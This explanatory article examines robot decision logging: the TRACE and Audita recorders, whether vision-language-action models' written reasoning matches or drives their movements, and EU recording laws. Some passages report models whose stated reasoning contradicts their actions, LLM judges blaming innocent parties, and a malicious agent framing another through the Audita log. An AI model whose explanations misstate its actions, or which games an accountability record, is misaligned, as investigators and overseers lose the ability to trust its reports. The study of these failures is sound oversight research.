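The conditions can help an investigator locate a fault. If a security camera showed that the worker was actually 2.3 m away, the robot should only have slowed down, and the likely fault would be in the distance estimate. But the conditions are incomplete, because the record doesn't show which rule takes priority. With a worker at 1.5 m and a risk of 0.1, the robot would continue under the last condition, although the paper treats anyone closer than 2 m as inside the safety threshold. An investigator would therefore want to test the conditions by replay.

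### Three scores for a log

Temel proposes three measures of whether someone could reconstruct a decision from the log. Evidence traceability (ET) is the share of the factors behind a decision that the log links to a sensor reading:

ET = factors with a logged link to a sensor reading ÷ all factors

The stop had two factors, distance and risk. Both lead back to the laser scan, so ET is 2 ÷ 2, or 100 percent. If the link between the scan and the cluster of points were missing, neither factor would lead back to a sensor and ET would be zero. A second version of the measure gives partial credit, so a log that documents two of the three levels behind each factor scores 0.67.

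Temporal continuity (TC) measures gaps in the log:

TC = 1 − total length of the gaps ÷ length of the period

At ten decisions a second, one missing record leaves a 0.1-second gap. Over 10 seconds, that gives a TC of 1 − 0.1 ÷ 10, or 99 percent. TC is the same whether the missing record is from an empty aisle or from the moment the robot hit someone.

Decision reconstructability (DR) multiplies three values, each of which is 1 if the item is in the log and 0 if it isn't:

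DR = action × alternatives × rationale

The record of the stop contains all three, so DR is 1. Without the alternatives it would be 0.

### The simulated warehouse

Temel tested TRACE in a simulated warehouse of 50 by 30 metres. The five scenarios were a clear path, a pedestrian crossing at medium distance, a pedestrian closer than 2 m, several pedestrians, and a forklift on a collision course. Each ran for 100 decision cycles, for a total of 500 cycles, or 50 seconds of operation. The paper reports an ET of 98.6 percent, a TC of 99.0 percent and a DR of 98.1 percent. Logging added about 0.12 milliseconds to each cycle.

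The figure for reconstructability is wrong. The paper states that 23 of the 500 records were not fully reconstructable, which gives:

(500 − 23) ÷ 500 = 95.4%

The published 98.1 percent matches the average of the five scenario scores, which run from 96.6 to 99.0 percent. But 100 decisions that each score 0 or 1 can't average 96.6 percent. The continuity figures also conflict, because the text reports five missing records while the scenario scores imply only one.

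Correcting the arithmetic would not make the test much stronger, because the result mostly reproduces the failure rates built into the simulation. Temel programmed it to cut off 2 percent of rationales and to let 2.5 percent of the "would have" conditions time out. If the two faults occur independently, 95.6 percent of records avoid both, which is almost exactly the result that 23 failures give.

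The paper also compares its approach with LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output and were not meant to be recorders. It gives LIME a traceability score of 25 to 30 percent and SHAP a score of 30 to 35 percent, but Temel estimated these scores from what the methods can do in principle, without running them.

The paper acknowledges that no investigator took part either. This matters because DR checks only that the fields are present. A robot that logged "obstacle" as the rationale for every action would score 100 percent. The invented delivery robot that hit the crate would too, because its log has the action, an alternative and a reason. Its ET would also be 100 percent, because the reason rests on a merged distance of 2.1 m that traces back to two sensors. ET also counts only the factors in the log, so a decision that depended on ten things can score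 100 percent even if the software logged only two of them.

A better test would be to plant a known fault, give some investigators the full TRACE record and others a plain log of sensor readings and commands, and count how often each group finds the fault.

### Storing every alternative

Temel estimates that each decision cycle takes 2 to 5 kilobytes. At the lower figure, a robot working around the clock would produce:

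2,000 bytes × 10 × 86,400 seconds = 1.73 GB a day

The paper gives a range of 1.7 to 4.2 GB of data per robot per day. It calculates a total of more than 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes) for 100,000 robots over six months, the retention period it takes from the EU's AI Act. That total uses the low end of the range, and the high end would give about 76 petabytes. Temel projects that compression could reduce the 30 petabytes to between 2 and 5, but has not tested this.

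TRACE's records are too small to hold images. They identify the sensor and region an object came from, but an investigator needs a separate recording to see that region.

To save space, TRACE would keep full records for 24 hours. After that, it would keep full records only of decisions the software had flagged, and summaries of the rest. If a worker reported an injury three days after an apparently routine stop, only a summary of the stop would remain.

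### Signed commands in Audita

TRACE follows one robot. In a warehouse with a planning program, robots from several makers and a human supervisor, the companies and people involved can blame one another for an accident. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a way to work out which commands caused the accident and how much each one contributed.

Every message between the participants has five parts: its author, its content, the hashes of the earlier messages the author is acting on, its intended effect, and a digital signature. By citing a message this way, the author admits acting on it, so the investigator doesn't have to guess the connection from the timing. The recorder rejects commands that don't cite an earlier message.

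At the end of each fixed period, the recorder combines all the message hashes into one, links it to the previous period's hash, as in the León recorder's chain, and publishes it. The manufacturer, operator, insurer and regulator all hold the same value, so none of them can rewrite the record unnoticed. If someone deletes a message, the published record still lists its hash and author, and Audita reports the message as missing. A signed message takes 393 bytes, and the record of a complete incident takes about 118 kilobytes.

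An investigator first defines the harmful outcome, such as a robot coming within 0.5 m of a person, and follows the citations back from it. Audita then checks whether each command's effect happened and contributed to the outcome. Suppose a planner orders a dangerous movement, a supervisor halts the robot in time, and a later command from another source causes an accident. The planner may have broken a rule, but Audita drops its command from the list of causes because the command's effect never happened.

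### Two commands, either sufficient alone

Audita grades each remaining command by the formula

responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other commands that would have to be absent before removing this one prevented the harm.

In this invented case, a cart is 6 metres from a crossing and moving at 0.5 metres per second. A worker will be in the crossing between 3 and 5 seconds from now. Two planners, A and B, each order the cart to travel at 1.5 metres per second.

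| Commands the cart receives | Cart reaches the crossing after | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 s | Yes |
| A only | 4 s | Yes |
| B only | 4 s | Yes |
| Neither | 12 s | No |

Removing either A's or B's command alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one command at a time would clear both planners. Under Audita's formula, A's command makes a difference only when one other command is absent, so k is 1 and A's responsibility is ½, as is B's. With three such commands, each planner's responsibility would be ⅓.

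Suppose a safety lock had kept B's command from reaching the motors. The two planners would have sent the same messages, but A's responsibility would be 1 and B's would be 0. A log of commands can't distinguish these cases unless it also records what each command did.

These numbers are not shares of the blame, and anyone who read only the numbers would blame the wrong party in Du and Chen's version of the case. There, a dispatcher receives both proposals and passes one order to the robot. Removing that order alone would have prevented the accident, so the dispatcher gets 1, twice as much as either planner who wanted the higher speed. The robot also gets 1. Audita marks the dispatcher and the robot as "conduits" that passed on what they received, and reports separately whether each participant broke a duty.

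Audita can also grade a command that nobody sent. If a supervisor was required to halt a robot when a person entered its area and did not, Audita counts the missing halt as a possible cause and inserts it in the replay. The missing halt and the robot's movement order both get a grade of 1, but only the supervisor broke a duty. This is probably the most useful part of the design. Of the 42 public records of robot accidents that Du and Chen collected, 11 involved a missing safeguard and another 7 involved a machine that started unexpectedly during maintenance. None involved two commands that were each sufficient to cause the accident, a case that comes from legal theory.

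Grading omissions requires a list of duties fixed in advance, and the result depends heavily on that list. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of fault changed in 69.8 percent of cases.

### Replay with a command removed

Audita reports a suspected command as a cause only if replaying the episode without it lowers the risk of harm by at least a set margin. For the cart, the replay leaves out both commands. Replay requires the original software, model, random seeds and simulator.

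Even then, the replays have to run one at a time, because running several together can change the order in which a processor adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A difference that small can occasionally change a word in a language model's output, which can then change the whole plan.

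Du and Chen tested Audita in a simulated facility on five kinds of incident, with 300 examples of each. They measured the total difference between the reported and the correct responsibility grades:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Audita | 0.000 |
| Language model that reads the whole log | 0.303 |
| Removing one command at a time | 0.433 |
| Shapley values, which average each participant's effect over many combinations | 0.452 |

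The researchers also tested 300 accidents that no participant had caused. Audita blamed nobody, while the language models named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. When they forged entries in an unsigned copy of the log, an innocent participant was blamed in all 450 tests. The same forgeries did not affect the signed record.

The test compared the software's answers with those of a separately written program that used the same definition of responsibility and the same predictable simulator. The perfect score therefore shows only that the software applies its formula correctly. The test did not involve a physical robot or examine whether a court or an accident investigator would accept the formula.

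In a less artificial test, teams of language models solved mathematical word problems. Audita had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language-model judge. With the smallest of three models, however, Shapley values had a lower error (0.041) than Audita (0.111).

Computing time is a practical limit. A case with 8 candidate causes took 0.92 seconds and one with 14 took 62 seconds, so the time roughly doubled with each added candidate. At that rate, 20 candidates would take more than an hour.

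### Hosted models and unrecorded influence

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions: the software can run again exactly as before, participants influence each other only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key.

The first assumption fails when the language model runs on a provider's servers and the operator can't control its version or how it processes requests. Audita then reruns each version of the episode many times and compares how often the harm occurs. For 95 percent confidence, the observed risk has to fall by the set margin plus an allowance for chance:

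2 × √(ln(4 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of reruns of each version. With 100 reruns the allowance is 30 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is 9. A command that raised the chance of a collision from 20 to 40 percent would therefore usually go undetected after 100 reruns. Replay is impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model.

Audita loses its advantage without replay. Du and Chen tried a reduced version on 184 existing logs that they could not rerun. It identified the responsible participant in 40.8 percent of cases, compared with 41 to 51 percent for language models reading the same logs.

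The second assumption is especially doubtful for robots, because they affect each other by moving around the same space. A cart that stops in an aisle can make another cart swerve without sending it a message. Du and Chen moved 31 percent of the coordination in their simulation off the recorded channel and found that 15.7 percent of the responsibility became invisible. Audita did not shift the missing responsibility onto another participant in 1,200 runs, but it clears participants based only on the recorded evidence.

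Even if the third assumption holds, a malicious participant can use its own key. It could follow the rule "send the dangerous command only if planner A has sent its usual message", which makes A's harmless message a real cause of the accident. In all 600 simulated attacks of this and a similar kind, the innocent participant's responsibility rose to 1. Audita never found that participant at fault, because it had broken no duty in the messages it sent.

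### Working memory in a neural network

The working memory described so far contains entries such as "obstacle at 2.1 m". Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that produces movements from camera images and a written instruction. Such a model may have no entry for the obstacle.

*Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how such models keep track of the past. One, MEM, combines recent video with written summaries of earlier events. NativeMEM compresses each past camera frame into a single token, a list of numbers that the network can process. MemoryVLA retrieves stored features from a memory bank. An investigator can read the written summaries but not the tokens or features.

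For these robots, working memory has to cover everything that the network's next output depends on:

| Part | What it is | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The instruction, earlier text and any summaries | The full text in the order the network received it |
| Images | Camera frames after cropping and resizing | The frames the network received |
| Stored features | Numbers that represent earlier frames or events | A snapshot |
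| Model version | The learned values, called weights, and the surrounding software | A hash of each |
| Random seed | The number that determines the program's random choices | The seed and the sampling settings |
| Activations | Intermediate results inside the network | Usually nothing, if exact replay is possible |

The seed matters because many of these models generate a movement by gradually refining random numbers, so the same picture and instruction can lead to different movements. Stored features need a snapshot because rebuilding them would require every frame that went into them, possibly from hours earlier. The hash of the weights lets the manufacturer keep them secret, as long as it preserves a matching copy.

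Activations take far more space than the rest. Suppose a network has 32 layers and processes 1,000 tokens for each decision, with 4,096 two-byte numbers per token in each layer:

32 × 1,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 262 MB

At ten decisions a second, storing the activations would take 2.6 GB every second. A replay with the same inputs, weights and seed regenerates them, so storing them makes sense only if the hardware can't repeat the calculation exactly. Even a complete copy would give an investigator a very large table of numbers, not a reason for the decision, and specialists might not be able to interpret it.

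### When the text and the movement disagree

Some models write out their reasoning before they act, for example "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". This text is another output of the network, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that it can differ from what the robot does. A manufacturer could easily copy it into TRACE's rationale field, where it would look like the explanation missing from other robots' logs.

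In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated robot arm that writes a plan and then carries it out. In one example, the plan is to pick up a can of soup, but the arm takes the cream cheese. On familiar tasks the plans were always right, and most failures came from the movements. The team had the model propose several movements, simulated the results and chose the movement whose result best matched the plan, which raised the success rate on familiar tasks by 8 percent.

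Driving models have the same problem. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared the manoeuvre a model wrote down with the path it planned, using about 20,000 scenes from German roads. The two agreed in 60.1 percent of cases for the basic model. Training for accurate paths raised this to 73.6 percent, and adding a reward for consistency raised it to 82.5 percent. These percentages are approximate because another language model, Gemini, judged the matches. In a check on this kind of judgement, Gemini agreed with the human majority in 83 of 94 cases.

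The team also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. In one, a model wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up. The model with the consistency reward responded properly in both its text and its planned path in five scenes (7.6 percent), against three (4.6 percent) for Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model. Foutter and colleagues describe this two-scene difference as a 1.6-fold improvement.

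### Whether the text causes the movement

Even when the text and the movement agree, the text may not have caused the movement. The network may choose a path directly from the images and separately write a plausible explanation. Researchers test for this by changing the text and keeping everything else the same. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes stopping the model after its reasoning, replacing that reasoning with a fixed passage, such as an argument for turning right, and letting the model decide from the same images and instruction.

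Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, applied such changes to four driving models. They might turn "nudge left" into "nudge right", for instance, and measure how far the planned path moved. Because a network can react to any new wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

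effect of meaning = change after the edit − change after the paraphrase

The effects were small compared with those of blanking out the cameras. The researchers also edited the pictures to remove objects that the models had named as reasons. They concluded overall that the written reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving.

An earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), goes further and describes reasoning and planning as almost entirely disconnected. When its driving model planned a path, nearly 27 percent of the attention in the last layer went to text supplied with the task and less than 2 percent to the images. Attention is the weight the network assigns to each part of its input, and it is weak evidence of cause. A version trained without images still planned well, which is stronger evidence for the study's claim.

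Other results suggest the opposite. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) corrected the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a model Manalu and colleagues had tested. In one scene, the model wrote that it could go because the light for through traffic was green, although it was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. With the corrected text, it planned to brake. Automatic corrections of this kind cut collisions by 30.4 percent in 300 difficult simulated drives.

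These findings are compatible. Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and an effect that looks small beside it can still prevent a crash. Karnik and colleagues also concentrated on reasoning that was likely to be wrong, where a correction can make the most difference.

The same team got a different result with DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. With corrections, its statements about whether it was holding an object were accurate 90.2 percent of the time, up from 69.3 percent, but its success rate on 1,509 simulated tasks hardly changed. Yet *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) found that written reasoning had a large effect in the same model. When the researchers corrupted the robot's instruction but supplied the reasoning it would have written for the correct one, it regained 47.8 percentage points of the success rate it had lost. Only the language identified the goal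 in these tasks, so the reasoning gave the robot information it could not get elsewhere. When the instruction is intact and the camera shows the gripper, the reasoning may add little.

Whether the written reasoning influenced a movement can therefore vary with the model, the situation and even the part of the text, so a general test of the model can't establish whether it did in a particular accident.

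### How to log a model's text

A recorder should keep the model's text word for word and give it a label such as "model text", rather than logging it as a reason. It should also log the planned and the measured movement, so that an investigator can at least see whether the robot did what the model wrote. If the recorder has saved the inputs and the manufacturer still has the model, the investigator can also test the text by replaying those inputs through the model.

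Suppose a neural network had been driving the delivery robot and had written "the corridor is clear, so I will continue" just before it hit the crate. The investigator reruns that moment 100 times with each of three texts, using the same 100 random seeds. These results are invented:

| Text given to the network | Runs in which the robot stops |
|---|---|
| The original | 1 |
| "Nothing is in the way, so I will keep going" | 2 |
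| "A crate is ahead, so I will stop" | 6 |

Subtracting the paraphrase's effect leaves 4 percentage points. The robot would almost certainly have hit the crate whatever the model had written, so the investigator should look for the cause in how the network handled the images. If the robot had stopped in 90 of the runs with the third text, the written sentence would have been an important cause of the collision, and the investigator would next need to find out why the model wrote that the corridor was clear.

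## What laws and standards require robots to record

TRACE and Audita would store far more than most manufacturers now have any reason to keep. From 20 January 2027, the European Union will require manufacturers of some robots to build in a record of safety-related decisions. The requirement comes from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which covers most machines with powered moving parts and replaces a directive from 2006.

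### What the Machinery Regulation requires

If a machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and works at varying levels of autonomy, its control system must record data on how its safety software makes decisions and keep the data for one year. Safety software performs safety functions, which are protective measures, such as stopping for a person, whose failure could increase a risk. The record's only official purpose is to show a national authority that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements, and the authority must give reasons for requesting it.

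Several other duties in the regulation would also help an investigator:

| Duty | Machines covered | How long | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record data on safety-related decisions | Self-evolving | 1 year after collection | May show what the robot took to be true and why it acted |
| Log interventions and new versions of safety software | All with a control system | 5 years after the upload | Shows which versions the robot received |
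| Collect evidence of changes to software or its configuration | All | No period given | May reveal tampering or altered settings |
| Identify the installed software needed for safe operation | All | Available at all times | Shows which program to use for replay |
| Tell operators what the machine is going to do and why | Self-evolving, where relevant | Not a recording duty | Shows what people knew, if someone saves it |

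The last row is odd because a robot may have to explain its plans to the person beside it but not have to keep a copy of the explanation. A manufacturer could easily save the explanation with the decision data. An investigator could then compare the two, which would have exposed the CORTEX robot's statement "more than four persons".

### Robots outside the rule

The one-year logging requirement probably would not apply to the hypothetical delivery robot, because its sensor weights and 1.0 m stopping distance never change and nothing about it is self-evolving. But as its log illustrates, an investigator very much needs such a record even when a robot's rules are fixed.

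The duty clearly applies to a robot whose neural network keeps learning while the robot is in use. But many manufacturers train a network in advance and then freeze it, and they could argue that a frozen network doesn't evolve. If authorities accept that argument, the duty won't cover many of the robots whose decisions are hardest to explain.

The Machinery Regulation also excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. This would normally exclude a robot vacuum cleaner for the home, but it is less clear whether a care robot counts as a household appliance. The regulation excludes motor vehicles too. Separate vehicle rules, such as UN Regulation 157 and China's GB 44497-2024, cover data storage in automated cars.

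Older robots can also stay in use without the new recorder. EU countries cannot block the sale of machines that reached the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027.

### Whether the record would explain a decision

The phrase "decision-making process" is broad enough to include reasons, but the provision doesn't list any data fields. If the delivery robot did learn from experience, the duty would apply to its stopping rule, which is a safety function. The process would clearly include the merged distance of 2.1 m, the decision to drive on and the reason for it, and arguably the two raw readings. It probably wouldn't include the robot's task and goal, because they have nothing to do with safety.

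A manufacturer might read the duty more narrowly and log an entry only when the safety function acts. Such a log would be useless in the crate accident because the stopping rule never applied, so no decision would be recorded. To explain such accidents, the log has to include every check, even those that led to no action.

Standards could specify which fields a robot must log. The IEEE transparency standard, finalized as IEEE 7001-2021, is a possible model because its draft ranked logging the reasons for decisions above logging the decisions alone.

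Limiting the recording requirement to safety functions could exclude whole accidents. In the fictional fall at home, the care robot didn't call for help. A manufacturer could argue that the alarm is a service to the resident, not a protective measure, because the robot didn't create the danger. The log would then include the robot's movements near the resident but might not include its failure to detect her fall.

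### What fits into a year

Retention for a year also affects which data a manufacturer will choose. The figures below extend the storage rates of earlier designs to a year of continuous operation:

| Log | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical black box draft, sensor records without pictures | 10 MB | 3.7 GB |
| TRACE, low estimate | 1.73 GB | 630 GB |
| ARMAR-III recording, filtered and compressed | 18 GB | 6.7 TB |
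| ARMAR-III recording, unfiltered | 3.1 TB | 1,100 TB |

A year of text records fits on an ordinary memory card or disk, but a year of unfiltered camera data would need a small data centre for each robot, so manufacturers will probably keep merged values and discard the raw ones. An authority could then follow the software's steps but not judge whether its model of its surroundings was reasonable. Merged values alone presented the same difficulty in the Tempe crash. A better compromise would be to keep merged values and decisions for the full year, and raw data for the minutes around any collision, emergency stop or complaint.

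One year is a short time to keep data that may be needed in a legal dispute. The plaintiffs in the Tesla Autopilot case asked for the crash data four years after the crash, and under a one-year rule a manufacturer could lawfully have deleted it three years earlier. The provision has no clause that pauses the one-year period when somebody is hurt.

The log of software versions lasts longer, but its five-year period starts at the upload, not the accident. If a robot received its software in March 2027 and injured someone in February 2032, the log entry could be deleted a month later. An investigator could still identify the software from the robot, unless an update had replaced it. Even with the right version, an investigator can't replay the accident once the recorded inputs are gone.

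Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require a "software bill of materials", a list of the components in a program, from 11 December 2027, according to CMS's *Physical AI*. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with deadlines of 24 and 72 hours. An investigator who saw such a report would know that someone may have fed the recorder false data, as the virus in the robotic dog could have done.

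### Who gets to read it

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a warehouse forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. When a colleague of the driver steps out from behind boxes, the software fails to recognise a person and the forklift doesn't brake. The driver and the safety representative have no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure.

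A forklift sold after January 2027 should have such a record if its braking software is self-evolving. But the Machinery Regulation would not give the driver or the safety representative a right to see it. They would have to persuade a national authority to request the data. The authority must keep personal data confidential, and it must also protect trade secrets unless disclosure is in the public interest. So it might tell the driver that the forklift met the requirements without explaining why it failed to brake.

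A prosecutor may still be able to get the data after a serious injury, because the confidentiality rules don't override duties to provide information under criminal law. A warehouse company can also negotiate access before it buys the forklifts. The Legal 500 advises robotics companies to set out in their supply and deployment contracts how data can be accessed after an incident. Such terms would help the warehouse company, but the driver would benefit only if the company shared the data.

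### The AI Act and the 2026 changes

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. National authorities can ask to see these logs.

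These rules focus on events and don't expressly require the reasons for them. If the CORTEX robot's causal log had no "cause" column, it would show that the robot stopped following the therapist and raised an alarm, but not that it had lost sight of them. Providers could also record causes, and some systems may be impossible to monitor properly without them, but Article 12 leaves providers a lot of room to record only what happened.

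In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date depends on why a system is high-risk:

- **Because of its use.** Systems on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- **Because it is part of a regulated product.** These systems must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

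Most robots with high-risk AI would have belonged to the second group. But the Omnibus also took machinery out of the part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements apply directly, so Articles 12 and 19 will not directly bind a warehouse robot's manufacturer. Instead, the European Commission must use delegated acts to add requirements that reflect those articles to the Machinery Regulation. Delegated acts are detailed rules that take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects within two months. Either can extend that period by two months. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

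The Machinery Regulation's recording duty starts in January 2027 and requires records to be kept for twice as long as the AI Act's minimum. Ståhl and Romani are therefore too pessimistic about recording when they describe the wait for the AI Act to apply to machinery as a two-year limbo. But for about eighteen months, the Machinery Regulation's duty will be the only one of the two that applies to machinery, and it covers safety decisions rather than events in general.

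The delegated acts could also settle the question of frozen neural networks, but they may not. The AI Act's definition of AI doesn't depend on whether a system keeps learning after release. But an AI safety component is high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment, and the Machinery Regulation's list of products for special assessment mentions machine learning only where behaviour is self-evolving.

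The preamble to the Omnibus excludes AI from the meaning of "safety component" if the provider intends it solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or efficiency. The delivery robot's navigation software should still count, even though its manufacturer might say it is there to automate deliveries, because the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people. Ståhl and Romani worry that narrowing the definition further could exclude even AI-supported braking.

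### Two rules in one surgical robot

Medical devices did not get the same exemption as machinery. Sidley's *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption*, written before the final vote, points out that a surgical robot may contain both. Software that moves the arm, limits its force or avoids collisions is arguably part of the machinery, while software that recognises tissue or guides the surgeon is more likely to be part of a medical device.

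An accident could easily involve both. For example, the image software might mistake the edge of an organ, and the arm might then move exactly as instructed and cut too deep. The image software would come under the AI Act, which requires event logs to be kept for at least six months. The arm's safety software might come under the Machinery Regulation, which requires decision data to be kept for a year. After eight months, an investigator might have a detailed record of the arm working correctly but no record of the image error that caused the cut. The manufacturer can avoid this by keeping both logs for a year and using the same clock for both.

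Surgical robots may also escape the AI Act's logging rules for years. Under the Omnibus, if a provider lawfully sells one unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Only a significant change to the design ends this exemption. (For systems intended for public authorities, it ends on 2 August 2030 in any case.)

### What a missing log could cost

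The revised Product Liability Directive may give manufacturers their strongest reason to record data, though it doesn't require anyone to do so. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. According to The Legal 500, it expressly extends strict liability to software and AI. Under strict liability, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

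Proving a defect is difficult when the manufacturer holds all the data. Under the directive, a person who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect when a product doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A claimant might invoke this presumption if a robot lacks the required decision record, although the manufacturer could reply that a recorder doesn't prevent injuries.

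Disclosure can explain a robot's decision better than the recording rules can, because it isn't limited to the log. A court could order a manufacturer to produce a design document containing a rule like Uber's one-second suppression of braking, while still protecting trade secrets.

A company can disclose only the data it still has. A manufacturer that deletes its decision data after one year has complied with the Machinery Regulation but has nothing left to hand over. Some companies may find this attractive, but they would also lose any evidence in their own favour. Complying with the recording rules is also not a defence in itself. Sidley notes that a manufacturer can face a strict liability claim over an AI component even if the component met the AI Act's requirements.

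### An audit of a hospital robot

A trial audit gives some idea of how these laws will work in practice. *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act* (Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt, 2026) describes an audit method developed for robots that clean ventilation systems in European hospitals. The robots use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, often in simulation, which movements earn a reward.

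The team turned legal duties such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale into specific audit criteria. It also found that an audit started early in development improves the robot. But evidence from simulation could not establish that the robot would be safe in a real building. The team concluded that existing audit methods, mostly designed for ordinary software and AI that learns from labelled examples, are not good enough for robots.

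A decision log from real ventilation ducts could narrow the gap between simulation and reality. If the robot slipped on dust that the simulated ducts didn't contain, its measured movement would differ from the commanded one. The log would help less with another difficulty that Lucaj and colleagues identify, the opacity of the learned controller, because such a controller may never produce a reason that could be recorded.

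The Machinery Regulation's safety requirements are mandatory, but where current technology cannot meet an objective, the manufacturer has to come as close to it as possible. For a learned controller, that should mean saving everything needed for a replay, so that an authority could at least test which change in the inputs would have altered the movement.

### Recording people at home

More detailed recordings help investigators but are also more intrusive. CMS describes a robot with cameras as a continuous source of data processing. The AI Act's logging duties don't override EU data protection law, which allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. The Machinery Regulation's one-year retention period gives a manufacturer a good reason to keep safety data for that long, but it doesn't justify keeping the same recordings to train a new model.

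Leaving images out of a log only partly protects privacy. The sample log for the CORTEX robot shows when a resident had therapy and whether he had ordered food. A year of such entries would reveal a person's health and daily habits.

China may set stricter limits. In December 2026 its industry ministry said it would seek public comment on a proposal to develop a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots (Global Times, 2026). The standard is at an early stage and not yet binding. The proposal includes informed consent, automatic safeguards in private settings and encrypted storage of biometric data such as faces. It would also require data to be deleted within set time limits, which Global Times doesn't specify, and everything on a robot to be irreversibly erased when its owner scraps it. The rules could affect many homes and workplaces, since an official expected China to produce more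 than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026.

Erasing data when a robot is scrapped is the most worrying part for investigators, because a badly damaged robot is likely to be scrapped. A strict erasure rule could have destroyed the only copy of the Tesla crash file that the plaintiffs could find. The standard should therefore suspend deletion after an injury until investigators have copied the relevant records.

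The robot can trigger that suspension after a collision it detects, but in the fictional fall at home, it never registered that anything had happened. A resident, relative or paramedic should also be able to trigger it, with a button on the robot or a call to the operator. If the recorder keeps pictures for one day, a neighbour who finds the resident the next morning might still be in time to preserve the pictures.

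The proposal would also give each robot a unique, tamper-proof identifier, which would make it easier to prove that a log came from a particular machine. Users would have to confirm intimate physical contact in advance. If a user later said they had never agreed, the logged confirmation could be the most important entry, but it might already have been deleted under a short deletion deadline.
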